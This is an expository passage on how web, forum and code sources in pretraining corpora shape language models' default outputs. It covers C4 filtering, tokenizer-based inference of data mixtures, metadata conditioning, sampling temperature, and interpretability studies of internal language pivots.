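C4's filters included simple rules that dropped lines with fewer than three words or no punctuation mark at the end. They also removed pages with fewer than five sentences or any word from a list of obscene terms. Together with the other filters, these rules cut 1.4 trillion tokens of English text to 156 billion. The punctuation rule alone would strip most code from a programming page and leave the prose around it, so a model trained on C4 could learn to discuss programming much better than to write code.

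The list of obscene terms used to filter C4 removed 8% of the pages and 21% of the tokens. Without it, C4 would have had 395 million pages instead of 365 million, and 198 billion tokens instead of 156 billion. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities.

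Google Patents supplied more text to C4 than any other site. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of these pages were machine translations. C4 therefore contained a good deal of machine-written English before chatbots became common. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Server location is an imperfect guide to where an author lives, since many sites use servers abroad.

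Sites within C4 can also present the same subject differently. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Across C4, 73.2% of these words were positive in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" and 65.7% in those that mentioned "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from *The New York Times* and disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera. A model's associations with a subject could therefore depend on which sites supply more of the text about it.

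In 2023 *The Washington Post* ranked C4's sites by the number of tokens each supplied. Two of its journalists describe the work in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound*. They first asked for the 1,000 largest domains and found that they held only 8% of the tokens. They then obtained all 15.7 million domains and sorted about two-thirds of them into categories. Because the text is spread so thinly, no single site is likely to explain a broad habit of a model trained on C4, though many sites with similar writing could together explain one.

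Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* reports the *Post*'s main figures. Google Patents supplied 0.46% of the tokens, Wikipedia 0.19%, the document-sharing site Scribd 0.07% and *The New York Times* 0.06%. About half a million personal blogs also appeared, and the right-wing site Breitbart and the Russian state outlet RT were both among the 200 largest sources. The white-supremacist forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th, in the top 0.2% of domains. The data also included the message board 4chan and Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns. Kiwi Farms supplied 0.00004% of the tokens, or about 60,000 in a corpus of C4's size, which is less text than a typical novel.

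Word searches of such a corpus can mislead because they count every use of a word, whatever the context. The *Post*'s journalists found 72,000 mentions of "swastika" in C4, a count that would include both history lessons and propaganda. The harm that extremist text might do to a model also depends on what the model learns from it, which a token count does not measure.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, applied the same measurements to ten corpora, including C4, a code collection and two sets of scientific papers. They put Google Patents below 0.05% of C4, a tenth of the figure Gizmodo reported. A difference in units may explain the conflict, because they count pages rather than tokens in part of their discussion, and patents are long. Some other corpora were much more concentrated. In mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual relative of C4, google.com accounted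 for more than 5% of the documents.

Standard website text was also common. The most frequent duplicate in OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl, was a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, which appeared 1.8 million times. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's training data, were duplicates. Standard text like this could be the source of passages that Kwon and Zou saw Llama repeat, such as an invitation to follow a blog on social media.

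Elazar and colleagues found that the share of documents flagged as containing toxic language varied widely between corpora, from 1% to 16.5% with an automatic classifier and from 0.01% to 16.6% with a search for listed toxic terms. A percentage for toxic text in "web data" therefore means little unless the corpus and detection method are named.

Developers of later corpora often start by blocking whole sites. The corpus in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) excludes 4.6 million domains and any web address that contains too many words from a weighted list. It also leaves out Wikipedia and arXiv, because its makers expected developers to add such sources separately. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes an adult-content list of about 3.7 million entries for a 2022 version of OSCAR. The list comes from blocklists that schools commonly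 use to control internet access.

Blocklists made for spam and pornography may not include an extremist forum. If the forum's pages pass, whether they stay in the training data depends on the quality classifier. A thread of insults would probably score low in a system like Olmo 3's because it has little in common with a patient explanation, but a fluent propaganda article might score well.

### How Reddit and Stack Exchange enter

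Reddit first influenced training data through the links its users posted, rather than through their conversations. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from the text of pages that Reddit posts linked to, as Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Data Mixture Inference*. Users' choice of links served as the quality filter, so subjects popular on Reddit were more likely to enter the corpus than subjects its users ignored. OpenWebText, a public re-creation of WebText, contains about 8 million documents.

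Other developers have used the forum text itself. Meta reported that Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow, supplied 2% of Llama's training data. According to Gizmodo, half of the dataset behind LaMDA, the Google model that first powered the Bard chatbot, came from public forums. Google designed LaMDA for conversation, which may explain the large share.

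Olmo 3's pretraining mix has no separate entry for Reddit or Stack Exchange, so their pages can enter only through the general crawl. In the stage after pretraining, Reddit supplies 5.9% of the tokens, in the form of multiple-choice questions. Ettinger and colleagues selected Reddit forums on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turn posts and their comments into questions in seven formats. They wanted to improve scores on multiple-choice tests, and in a trial run the questions raised the score on one group of these tests by more than two points.

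The topics of these questions come from Reddit, but the wording comes from GPT-4o mini. A model trained on them could learn the subjects that Reddit's academic forums discuss without learning how their members write. It could also learn to produce exam questions. Kwon and Zou attributed Qwen's many multiple-choice questions to exam material, but a developer can also make such questions from forum threads, as Olmo 3's did. A source's name is therefore a poor guide to the style a model learns from it if another model has rewritten the text.

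### Crawler blocks and licensing deals

A website can use a robots.txt file to ask named crawlers to stay away, though nothing forces a crawler to obey. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) studies what happens when developers honour these requests. Its list of crawlers includes OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Blocking CCBot has the widest effect because so many corpora start from Common Crawl. The block keeps the site's new pages out of all those corpora, but earlier Common Crawl snapshots still contain its older pages.

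Some of a site's text remains in the training data even when a developer removes every page that its owner has asked crawlers not to collect. In a version of the FineWeb-Edu corpus filtered this way, the study still found long verbatim passages from *The New York Times* and Stack Exchange. One passage came from a *Times* article quoted on unilad.co.uk. Popular text is more likely than obscure text to remain after filtering because other sites are more likely to have copied it.

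In 2024 Reddit and Stack Overflow each agreed to give Google and OpenAI paid access to their content. A company with such an agreement can train on posts that an open project may have to leave out. Commercial models may therefore have been trained on more forum text than the published corpora suggest, and the difference could grow as more sites block crawlers.

### What a tokenizer reveals about secret data

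Hayase and colleagues found a way to estimate the make-up of a tokenizer's training data from the tokenizer alone. Most language models use tokenizers built with byte-pair encoding. The training program starts with single bytes, which in English text are mostly single characters, and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a large sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then counts again, tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer includes an ordered list of these merges, which shows the most frequent pair at each step. Many developers of closed models have published these lists so that customers can estimate the cost of a request.

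The order is informative because different kinds of text favour different pairs. Suppose a tokenizer's data consisted only of English prose and Python code, and let α be the share of Python. In a sample of Python, a pair of spaces occurs 40 times per thousand characters and "th" occurs 5 times. In English prose the counts are 1 and 30. (All these numbers are invented.) If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, they must have been at least as common as "th" in the mixture:

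40α + 1(1 − α) ≥ 5α + 30(1 − α)

This holds only if α is at least 45%. Suppose the next merge was "in", which now occurs 8 times in Python and 20 times in English, and that it beat a pair of brackets with counts of 28 and 2. Then

8α + 20(1 − α) ≥ 28α + 2(1 − α)

which requires α to be at most 47%. Two merges have already narrowed Python's share to between 45% and 47%.

A real tokenizer has many more merges and categories, but each step gives inequalities of the same form:

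Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p) for every other pair p

Here αᵢ is the share of category i, m is the pair that the tokenizer merged, and cᵢ is the number of times a pair appears in a sample of category i after all the earlier merges. The samples never match the original data exactly, so some inequalities conflict. Hayase and colleagues allow violations and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that minimise their total size.

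In tests on tokenizers trained on known mixtures, the method's typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for five natural languages, about 0.06 points for five programming languages and about 1.3 points for five types of source, such as books, Wikipedia and general web pages. Random guesses were off by about 20 points. Types of source are harder to separate because English books and English web pages share most of their vocabulary.

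These tests were favourable because the samples came from the same collections as the tokenizers' training data. In a harder test with ten languages, Hayase and colleagues trained the tokenizers on general web text and took their samples from Wikipedia. The typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. The larger error is more realistic for commercial tokenizers, because outsiders can't sample their exact training data.

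The table gives some of their estimates. GPT-NeoX is an open model, and Gemma is a family of openly downloadable models from Google. The remaining text in each row was mostly academic papers and Wikipedia. The figures for code in Gemma and web text in Claude were calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Tokenizer | Code | English web text | English books | Non-English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
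| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 62.6% | 27.3% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% | 12.6% | 17.4% | 3.7% |
| Gemma | 25.9% | 25.6% | 12.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15.2% | 43.7% | 26.3% | 2.7% |

GPT-NeoX allows a partial check of the estimates because its tokenizer was trained on data from the Pile, a public corpus. The estimates broadly match its contents. The method also confirmed that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained almost entirely on English (99.1%). For GPT-4o's tokenizer, it found 39% non-English text, a large change from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All these tokenizers date from 2024 or earlier, and Anthropic did not publish the one it made for Claude 3.

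The categories are too broad for most questions about topical preferences, since Reddit, Stack Exchange and personal blogs all count as web text. For the commercial tokenizers, Hayase and colleagues treated code as one category, partly because they expected its mix of languages to resemble GitHub's. Olmo 3's developers deliberately departed from the natural mix, so that expectation may be wrong for other models too. Controlled tests showed that the method can separate programming languages, but these estimates don't indicate how much of the 62.6% was Python.

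A tokenizer's training data can also differ from the model's. One sign of this is a glitch token, which can trigger erratic output, often because it appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. Known examples include Chinese spam phrases and usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upward together. Developers may also use different data on purpose. For example, extra code in the tokenizer's data helps it encode indentation and common symbols efficiently, even if the model will train on less code.

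Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained Llama's tokenizer on a different mix of data from the model. Meta reported that Common Crawl and C4 supplied 82% of the model's training data and books 4.5%, but the researchers estimated from the tokenizer that its training data was 11.3% web text and 23.1% books. Some developers adapt an existing tokenizer instead of training their own. Meta built Llama 3's by adding 27,744 merges to the 100,000 in GPT-3.5's. Olmo 3's tokenizer also derives from GPT-3.5's, whose training data was 62.6% code according to estimates from the same method. That is about nine times the share of GitHub code in Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

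## How does a source's share of the data turn into a habit of the model?

During pretraining, a model learns to match how often each token follows a given text in its corpus. Suppose that after a certain passage, 70% of the training documents continue in Python and 30% in Java. The training program scores the model's predictions with a number called the loss and adjusts the model to lower it:

loss = −Σ q(x) log p(x)

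Here q(x) is how often x comes next in the data, and p(x) is the probability the model gives it. If the model predicts 70% for Python and 30% for the other language, matching the data, the loss is 0.61. Predicting 90% for Python raises the loss to 0.76, and treating the two languages as equally likely raises it to 0.69. The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the frequencies, so this objective alone does not train the model to always pick the more common option.

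A model that fitted its corpus perfectly and received no prompt would produce each kind of document in proportion to its mixture weight, measured in tokens rather than documents. If half the tokens come from forum posts of 200 tokens and half from papers of 10,000, the corpus contains 50 posts for every paper. Posts would then make up about 98% of the model's outputs but only half of its text. Kwon and Zou counted outputs, so their percentages would not equal a corpus's token shares even if the models had fitted it perfectly.

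Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested the prediction on two 1.3-billion-parameter base models trained on known proportions of each source. One model was trained on books, GitHub, Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and the other on those sources plus arXiv, C4 and Stack Exchange. They prompted each model with one random token, collected 2,048 outputs, and used a small classifier, trained on the original documents, to assign each output to a source.

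For most sources, the share of outputs was close to the true mixture weight. The classifier's main error was assigning some Common Crawl text to C4, which is a filtered part of Common Crawl. When Mansour and Heckel applied the seven-source classifier to the model trained on four sources, it assigned almost none of the output to arXiv or Stack Exchange, which were not in that model's training data. This is direct evidence that data shares carry over into output, but only for small base models and broad types of source. Mansour and Heckel did not check whether the programming languages within GitHub kept their proportions.

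Models can evidently also pick up habits from the software that processed their training text, as well as from the people who wrote it. Mansour and Heckel took three base models, each trained on a different filtered version of Common Crawl, and prompted them with a single token. A classifier trained on the original web text identified the right corpus for 89.15% of the models' outputs, compared with 89.76% for the web text itself. One of the three corpora, DCLM-Baseline, is easy to recognise because the software that extracted its text often put blank lines between sentences.

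### Inferring the source from the prompt

A prompt changes these proportions because it contains clues about what kind of document the model is continuing. *Steerable by Design* expresses this as a sum over sources, using Wikipedia and Reddit as the example:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, source) × p(source | text)

The term p(next token | text, source) is how one source would continue the text, and p(source | text) is the probability that the text comes from that source. The equation describes what a well-fitted model's predictions would equal. The model doesn't store a list of sources or explicitly compute this sum.

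Suppose that Reddit supplies 5% of the documents, and that the prompt contains a phrase 40 times likelier on Reddit than elsewhere. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the text comes from Reddit:

(0.05 × 40) / (0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 1) = 2 / 2.95 ≈ 68%

After one phrase, the probability that the text comes from Reddit has risen from 5% to 68%. If 60% of Reddit posts continue in the first person and only 10% of other documents do, the chance of a first-person continuation therefore rises from 12.5% to about 44%. A second, independent phrase that is equally strong evidence would raise the probability of Reddit to 98.8%.

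A source's share of the data matters most when the prompt contains little evidence of the source. In the same calculation, doubling Reddit's share to 10% raises the probability of Reddit from 68% to 82% after one such phrase, but only from 98.8% to 99.4% after two. A long, specific prompt mostly overrides the original proportions, while a topic-neutral prompt leaves them largely intact and can therefore reveal something about a corpus.

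Source inference also weakens the argument that, because public code is more varied, Python's lead must be artificial. What matters is Python's share of the documents that resemble the prompt, which can be much higher than its share of all code. In an invented example, software repositories supply 90% of the code, and a tenth of that is Python. Tutorials and answers to questions supply the other 10%, and half of that is Python, so Python makes up 14% of all the code. If a plain-English request is 30 times as likely to precede code in a tutorial or answer as in a repository, code that follows such a request has a 77% chance of coming from a tutorial or answer and a 41% chance of being Python. Nobody has measured these proportions for the models that Twist and colleagues tested.

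A model also bases each prediction on the text it has already written. If its first sentence happens to resemble a Reddit post, the next is more likely to resemble one too, so the first few tokens can have a large effect on the rest. A single output therefore usually settles into one kind of document instead of blending them all, and the proportions of the corpus show up only across many outputs.

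### How sampling enlarges a lead

A model's probabilities do not fully determine its output, because the software that picks each token can change them. The most common adjustment is temperature, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

new p(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability, so an option that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely as it. The table shows the effect when a single token determines which of three options the model picks, such as three programming languages.

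| Temperature | Most likely option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely option's share of samples approaches 100%, whether it started at 60% or 34%. A modest lead in the data can therefore become a near-constant default. Discarding the least likely tokens, as Kwon and Zou did, also enlarges a lead. If the software keeps only the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of the probability, the third option in the table disappears even at a temperature of 1, and the other two rise to 67% and 33%.

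Temperature acts on individual tokens, so lowering it does not always favour the most common choice. Suppose Python has 60% of the probability, split evenly between two opening tokens, and Java has 40%, all on one. At a temperature of 0.5, Python's lead shrinks to 53% against 47%. Near zero, the model always writes Java, because Java's opening is the most likely single token. This effect is more likely to affect subjects than programming languages, because an essay about memory, for example, can begin in many ways.

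Sampling cannot explain every default. GPT-4o-mini wrote every trading platform in Python even at a temperature of 1.0, so its probabilities must already have been heavily concentrated on Python. Source inference could have caused part of this concentration. Post-training could have too, since rewards can narrow a model's choices.

### Training with source labels

If a developer has trained a model on text with source labels attached, a user can put a label in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to infer the source. The sum over sources then reduces to a single term, p(next token | text, source).

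*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained with "control codes", which are labels taken from the existing structure of the data. According to *BOLD* (2021), the code "Wikipedia" corresponds to English Wikipedia, "Opinion" to a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and "Thought" to one for passing observations. CTRL can also estimate which part of the training data a passage most resembles by comparing how likely the passage is under each code.

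Users could steer CTRL only toward sources its developers had labelled. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared CTRL with its own method on seven topics and found matching CTRL codes for five, but none for the military or space. The paper also collected just one CTRL output per opening phrase. CTRL's sampling almost always picked the most likely token, as happens at very low temperatures, so further samples would mostly have repeated the first.

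Later researchers used labels mainly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao and colleagues propose MeCo, a method that puts each document's domain name at its start for the first 90% of training. The loss covers only the document, so the model learns to use the domain name but not to predict it. The last 10% omits the domain names so that the model can work without them afterwards.

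A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so MeCo used 33% less data. When both were trained on 160 billion tokens, MeCo scored only one percentage point higher (56.7% against 55.7%). Each result comes from a single training run, but the gain recurred in models of other sizes and with other web corpora.

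Gao and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to associate labels with kinds of text by asking it the same questions under two labels. One label came from 4chan, which is known for offensive posts, and the other from Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four multiple-choice benchmarks of science and common sense.

| Label in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
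|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The largest gap, 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA, is unlikely to be due to chance with about 1,000 questions per benchmark, although some of the differences of one or two points could be. The model's weights and the questions were identical, so the label alone changed how much of the model's knowledge appeared in its answers. This fits the idea that a model learns separate patterns for separate sources and the prompt determines which it follows. The test measured correct answers, but not which subjects the model brought up.

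A label can help even if the site it names is made up. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each benchmark, such as "www.factquizmaster.com". These addresses raised the MeCo model's average score by half a point, compared with only 0.1 points for the ordinary model. The MeCo model had apparently learned from real addresses to use the words inside them.

The labels improved training even when they had no meaning. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, so that every Wikipedia article carried the same code, the average remained 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by another language model gave 56.6%. Labels that showed only an ending such as "org" helped less. These results suggest that the benefit comes from showing the model which documents belong together. However, random strings would do little to steer the model toward an invented site,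 because a new string has no connection with anything in the training data.

A later result complicates this explanation. *Beyond URLs* added the same five meaningless tokens to nearly every sequence in place of a label. The tokens could not show which documents belonged together, yet the model's average score rose from 46.7% to 47.1%, compared with 47.7% for full web addresses. The model attended to these tokens differently in high-quality and low-quality documents, so it may have used them to sort documents by quality without a label.

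### Web addresses and topic labels

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared kinds of label for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Trained with full web addresses, the model matched ordinary training on 40% fewer tokens. Quality scores on a short scale and labels drawn from 24 topics and 24 formats did not speed up training. Web addresses helped when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8% against 46.7%), but made almost no difference without them (46.9% against 46.7%).

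Fan and colleagues also trained a model with the MeCo schedule and found no gain over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, the model or the evaluation software could be responsible. Web addresses still sped up training when they mixed labelled and plain text throughout, so the disagreement is more about MeCo's schedule than about labels in general. *Beyond URLs* later revised the finding about topics, reporting that quality scores and topic descriptions did speed up training when they were detailed enough, though coarse versions still had no effect.

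The coarse topic labels were more useful for steering. Fan and colleagues amplified a label's effect by comparing each token's score with the label (s₁) and without it (s₀):

new score = s₀ + γ(s₁ − s₀)

The label has no effect at γ = 0, its ordinary effect at γ = 1, and an exaggerated effect at higher values. GPT-4o rated continuations generated at γ = 1.5. On 50 health prompts, they scored 9.07 out of 10 with a topic and format label and 8.70 with the address of a medical news site. On history prompts, the scores were 7.15 and 6.73. These ratings cover qualities such as coherence and correctness, so they only indirectly measure how far a label changes the subject.

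Individual examples show the change of subject more clearly. Fan and colleagues gave the model the opening "Paris is known for" under three web addresses. With the medical news site's address, it wrote about medical excellence and discoveries. With that of *The New York Times*, it listed four plain facts about the city, and with Reddit's, it mentioned food, fashion, nightlife and cinema in a chatty tone. The Reddit version ended by naming a community called "REDdit", which suggests that the model was partly copying the address. The *Times* version reads more like a child's list than a newspaper article, so the model evidently did not adopt the source's style.

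Stronger steering can override facts. Given a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, the model gave a sensible political motive for Julius Caesar's assassination at γ = 1 before turning to Roman clothing. At γ = 2, it attributed the assassination to his taste in makeup, and at γ = 4, to his jewellery.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model that was also trained with labels, in this case for content type, language, domain and source. Unlike MeCo's, its training loss initially included the labels, so the model learned to predict them as well as use them. If it fitted the data perfectly, the probability it gave each label at the start of a document would equal that label's share of the training sequences. Its developers later removed the labels from the loss, expecting that the model had already learned to use them.

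### Where the simple account fails

The account so far assumes that a model fits its data well, but its average loss can hide serious failures to fit. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* tested this on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Each grammar had five levels of rules, and each level came in two versions, which gave 32 grammars. The researchers trained some models on strings alone and others on a set in which half the strings were labelled with their grammar. They then gave all the models unlabelled openings to complete.

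The model trained without labels produced a grammatical string from five-symbol openings 81% of the time, while the model trained with labels for all five levels never did. With 25-symbol openings, both succeeded about 82% of the time. Their average losses on unlabelled text were almost identical, even at the fifth symbol, so two models can predict text equally well on average and still differ greatly in what they produce from a short prompt. Real web text is far messier than these grammars, but the pattern resembles the result of Fan and colleagues, whose labelled model also gained only when prompts were long.

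Repetition is another complication, because a mixture weight counts every pass over a document. Two sources can have the same weight even if one supplies a million documents once each and the other supplies 10,000 documents a hundred times each. A model would have many more chances to memorise the smaller set, and could reproduce particular passages from it as well as its general style. Olmo 3 made roughly four passes over its mathematical web pages, and the mixture weights alone do not show whether four passes over one page affect a model's habits as much as one pass over each of four different pages.

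The order in which a model sees documents can also matter, and mixture weights don't capture it. Gao and colleagues compared two runs that both used 90% labelled text and 10% plain text. Mixing the two kinds throughout gave a benchmark average of 56.4%, while saving the plain text for the end gave 56.7%. That difference is small for single runs, though it reached 3.2 points on ARC-Easy. Leaving out the plain text lowered the average to 50.3% when the researchers tested the model without labels, so including some plain text mattered much more than its position. The experiment concerned labels, but order could also matter for other documents that developers save for late in training, such as the synthetic Python in Olmo 3.

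Finally, what a model learns from one source affects how well it predicts text from others. Mansour and Heckel trained eight small models on 3.2 billion tokens each. Seven were each trained on a different web corpus, and the eighth on equal parts of all seven. They then measured each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On unseen text from DCLM-Baseline, one of the seven corpora, the model trained only on that corpus scored 32.3. The mixed model scored 33.4, although only a seventh of its training text came from DCLM-Baseline. The models trained on the other six corpora scored between 45.4 and 57.2.

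The mixed model did nearly as well because the other corpora also contained most of what it needed to predict DCLM text, such as grammar and common facts. A small share of DCLM text may have been enough to teach the rest, including the blank lines between sentences. Similar transfer probably occurs between programming languages, which share many concepts and algorithms. Extra Java in a corpus could make a model better at Python without making it choose Java more often, so a source may affect what a model can do quite differently from how it affects what the model does by default.

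## What traces do programming languages and web communities leave inside a model?

Researchers have also looked for traces of languages and sources in a model's internal activity. A language or web community could be "dominant" in several senses. More of the model's internal components could respond to it than to others. The model could process meaning in a form closer to one language than to others, whatever language the text is in. Strengthening one component could also push the output toward a particular subject. Each sense needs its own measurement, and a language that ranks first on one may rank low on another.

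### Reading the middle layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, and every layer adds something to that vector. After the last layer, the model compares the vector h with a stored vector u for each token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(uₜ · h) / Σ exp(uₛ · h), summed over every token s

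The vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so researchers can apply this final step to earlier layers. This technique, called the logit lens, shows roughly which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied it to Llama-2, a family of Meta models from 2023. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training corpus and Chinese 0.13%, which still came to 2.6 billion tokens. In one task, each prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, and the model had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur". The researchers chose words whose Chinese and English versions were each a single token, so they could follow the probability of each version from layer to layer.

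In the first half of the layers, neither the English word "flower" nor its Chinese equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English led from about layer 41 to layer 70. The pattern was similar when the models had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence.

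Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because the model trained on so much English. The results look as if the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back, but the logit lens detects only the part of the vector that affects token scores, and that part was small in the middle layers.

### Does the internal pivot follow the training data?

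In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that models working in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin take the same detour through English for words that carry much of a sentence's meaning. They also changed the output by adding a chosen direction to the models' internal activity. Directions computed from English text worked better than directions computed from text in the language the model was reading and writing.

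If the training data produces the pivot, models trained on different data should have different pivots. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites earlier findings that support this. LLM-jp and Swallow, a version of Llama-2 adapted to Japanese, defaulted internally to their main training language instead of English. But these models differ from Llama-2 in more than one respect, so the comparison is not controlled.

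In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 178 million parameters on web text in five languages. English made up 20% to 90% of the text, depending on the model, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. The researchers trained one more model on only the four non-English languages. They then used an auxiliary network to split each model's activity into features, which are directions in that activity that ideally each correspond to one recognisable concept.

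For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues measured how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is language l's share of the text sequences that activate the feature. H is zero when only one language activates the feature and highest when all languages activate it equally. In every mixture, the most widely shared features were in the middle layers, while features in the early and late layers were more language-specific. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, so a shared internal form does not require English or any other dominant language.

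The mixture did affect how close that form was to English, but only modestly. As the share of English rose from 20% to 90%, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84%. However, the models were tiny by commercial standards, and the rise and fall across layers did not appear in a set of even smaller models with four layers.

The choice of measuring tool may matter as much as the data. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same internal vectors with three methods. One was the logit lens. Another, the tuned lens, first learns to convert each layer's vector into the form the last layer would produce. The third doesn't use the vocabulary and instead measures whether a vector resembles those the model produces when it reads Turkish, French, English or another language.

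On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the other methods did. The gap was especially wide for only moderately multilingual models, such as Llama 3.1. For Apertus, one of the most multilingual models compared, both the logit lens and the resemblance method found little English. The tuned lens has its own bias, because it learns to predict the final output and may erase a real English stage. Bayazit and colleagues could not determine which method was right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

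They also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found little systematic change. They had expected the extra training to pull the models toward English, since instruction data is often less multilingual than a pretraining corpus. The estimates changed much more during pretraining, which suggests that the corpus influences this trait more than post-training does, at least in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

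### C# near the centre, Python further out

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, asked whether programming languages have a pivot too. They tested the base models CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on translating programs between C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python. At each layer, they used the logit lens to find the ten most likely tokens and checked them against an English word list and the keywords of 22 programming languages.

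English words were the most common in the second half of the layers, followed by programming keywords. Among individual programming languages, the one the model had to write in was the most common, followed by C++ and C#. In one translation of a loop from Java to Rust, the middle layers produced "range" and "until", which are not keywords in either language but occur in other programming languages or in English. The model apparently represented the idea of a loop over a range before it represented the Rust notation.

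The lead of C++ and C# over other languages is weak evidence, because their unusually long keyword lists give them more chances of a match. Kargaran and colleagues also used a measure that does not involve keywords. They computed a vector for every version of 581 short pieces of code, each available in all seven languages. The alignment score for a pair of languages is the fraction of pieces whose vector in one language is more similar to the vector of its own translation than to that of any other piece in the other language.

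C# aligned best overall in both models, though Java and the other C-family languages came very close. Python aligned less well, and its nearest neighbour was JavaScript. Python was the usual default in Twist and colleagues' tests, so the language that models write by default is apparently not the one that aligns best internally. The two studies tested different models, but the contrast is a reason not to infer a model's default language from how closely languages align inside it.

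C#'s position also doesn't show that the training data contained a lot of C#. Java, C# and C++ have similar syntax, and the programs came from GeeksforGeeks, a tutorial site whose solutions to a problem keep the same structure and variable names in each language. Translations between these three languages therefore look alike, and a model trained on equal amounts of all seven languages might produce much the same ranking.

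Kargaran and colleagues next looked for neurons, a model's individual units, that were active mainly for one language. They used GitHub code in 11 languages and English Wikipedia articles to find these neurons, then switched them off and measured how much worse each model became at predicting text. In Llama 3.1, switching off one language's neurons usually harmed predictions for that language most. C# and Java were exceptions because their neurons were hard to separate from those of other languages. In CodeLlama, only English had clearly separate neurons, possibly because the model's later training, mainly on code, led the programming languages to share more neurons.

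*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) selected neurons by a different score, which also considers their effect on the training loss. It reports some neurons specialised for individual programming languages and others that matter for code in general. In both studies, switching neurons off tested which ones a model needs to handle a language, not how often it uses that language by default.

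### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single neurons are awkward to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to separate them. Researchers run a finished language model on a large collection of text and record its vector x at one layer for each token. They then train the autoencoder to convert x into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero, and to rebuild the original vector from that list:

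z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

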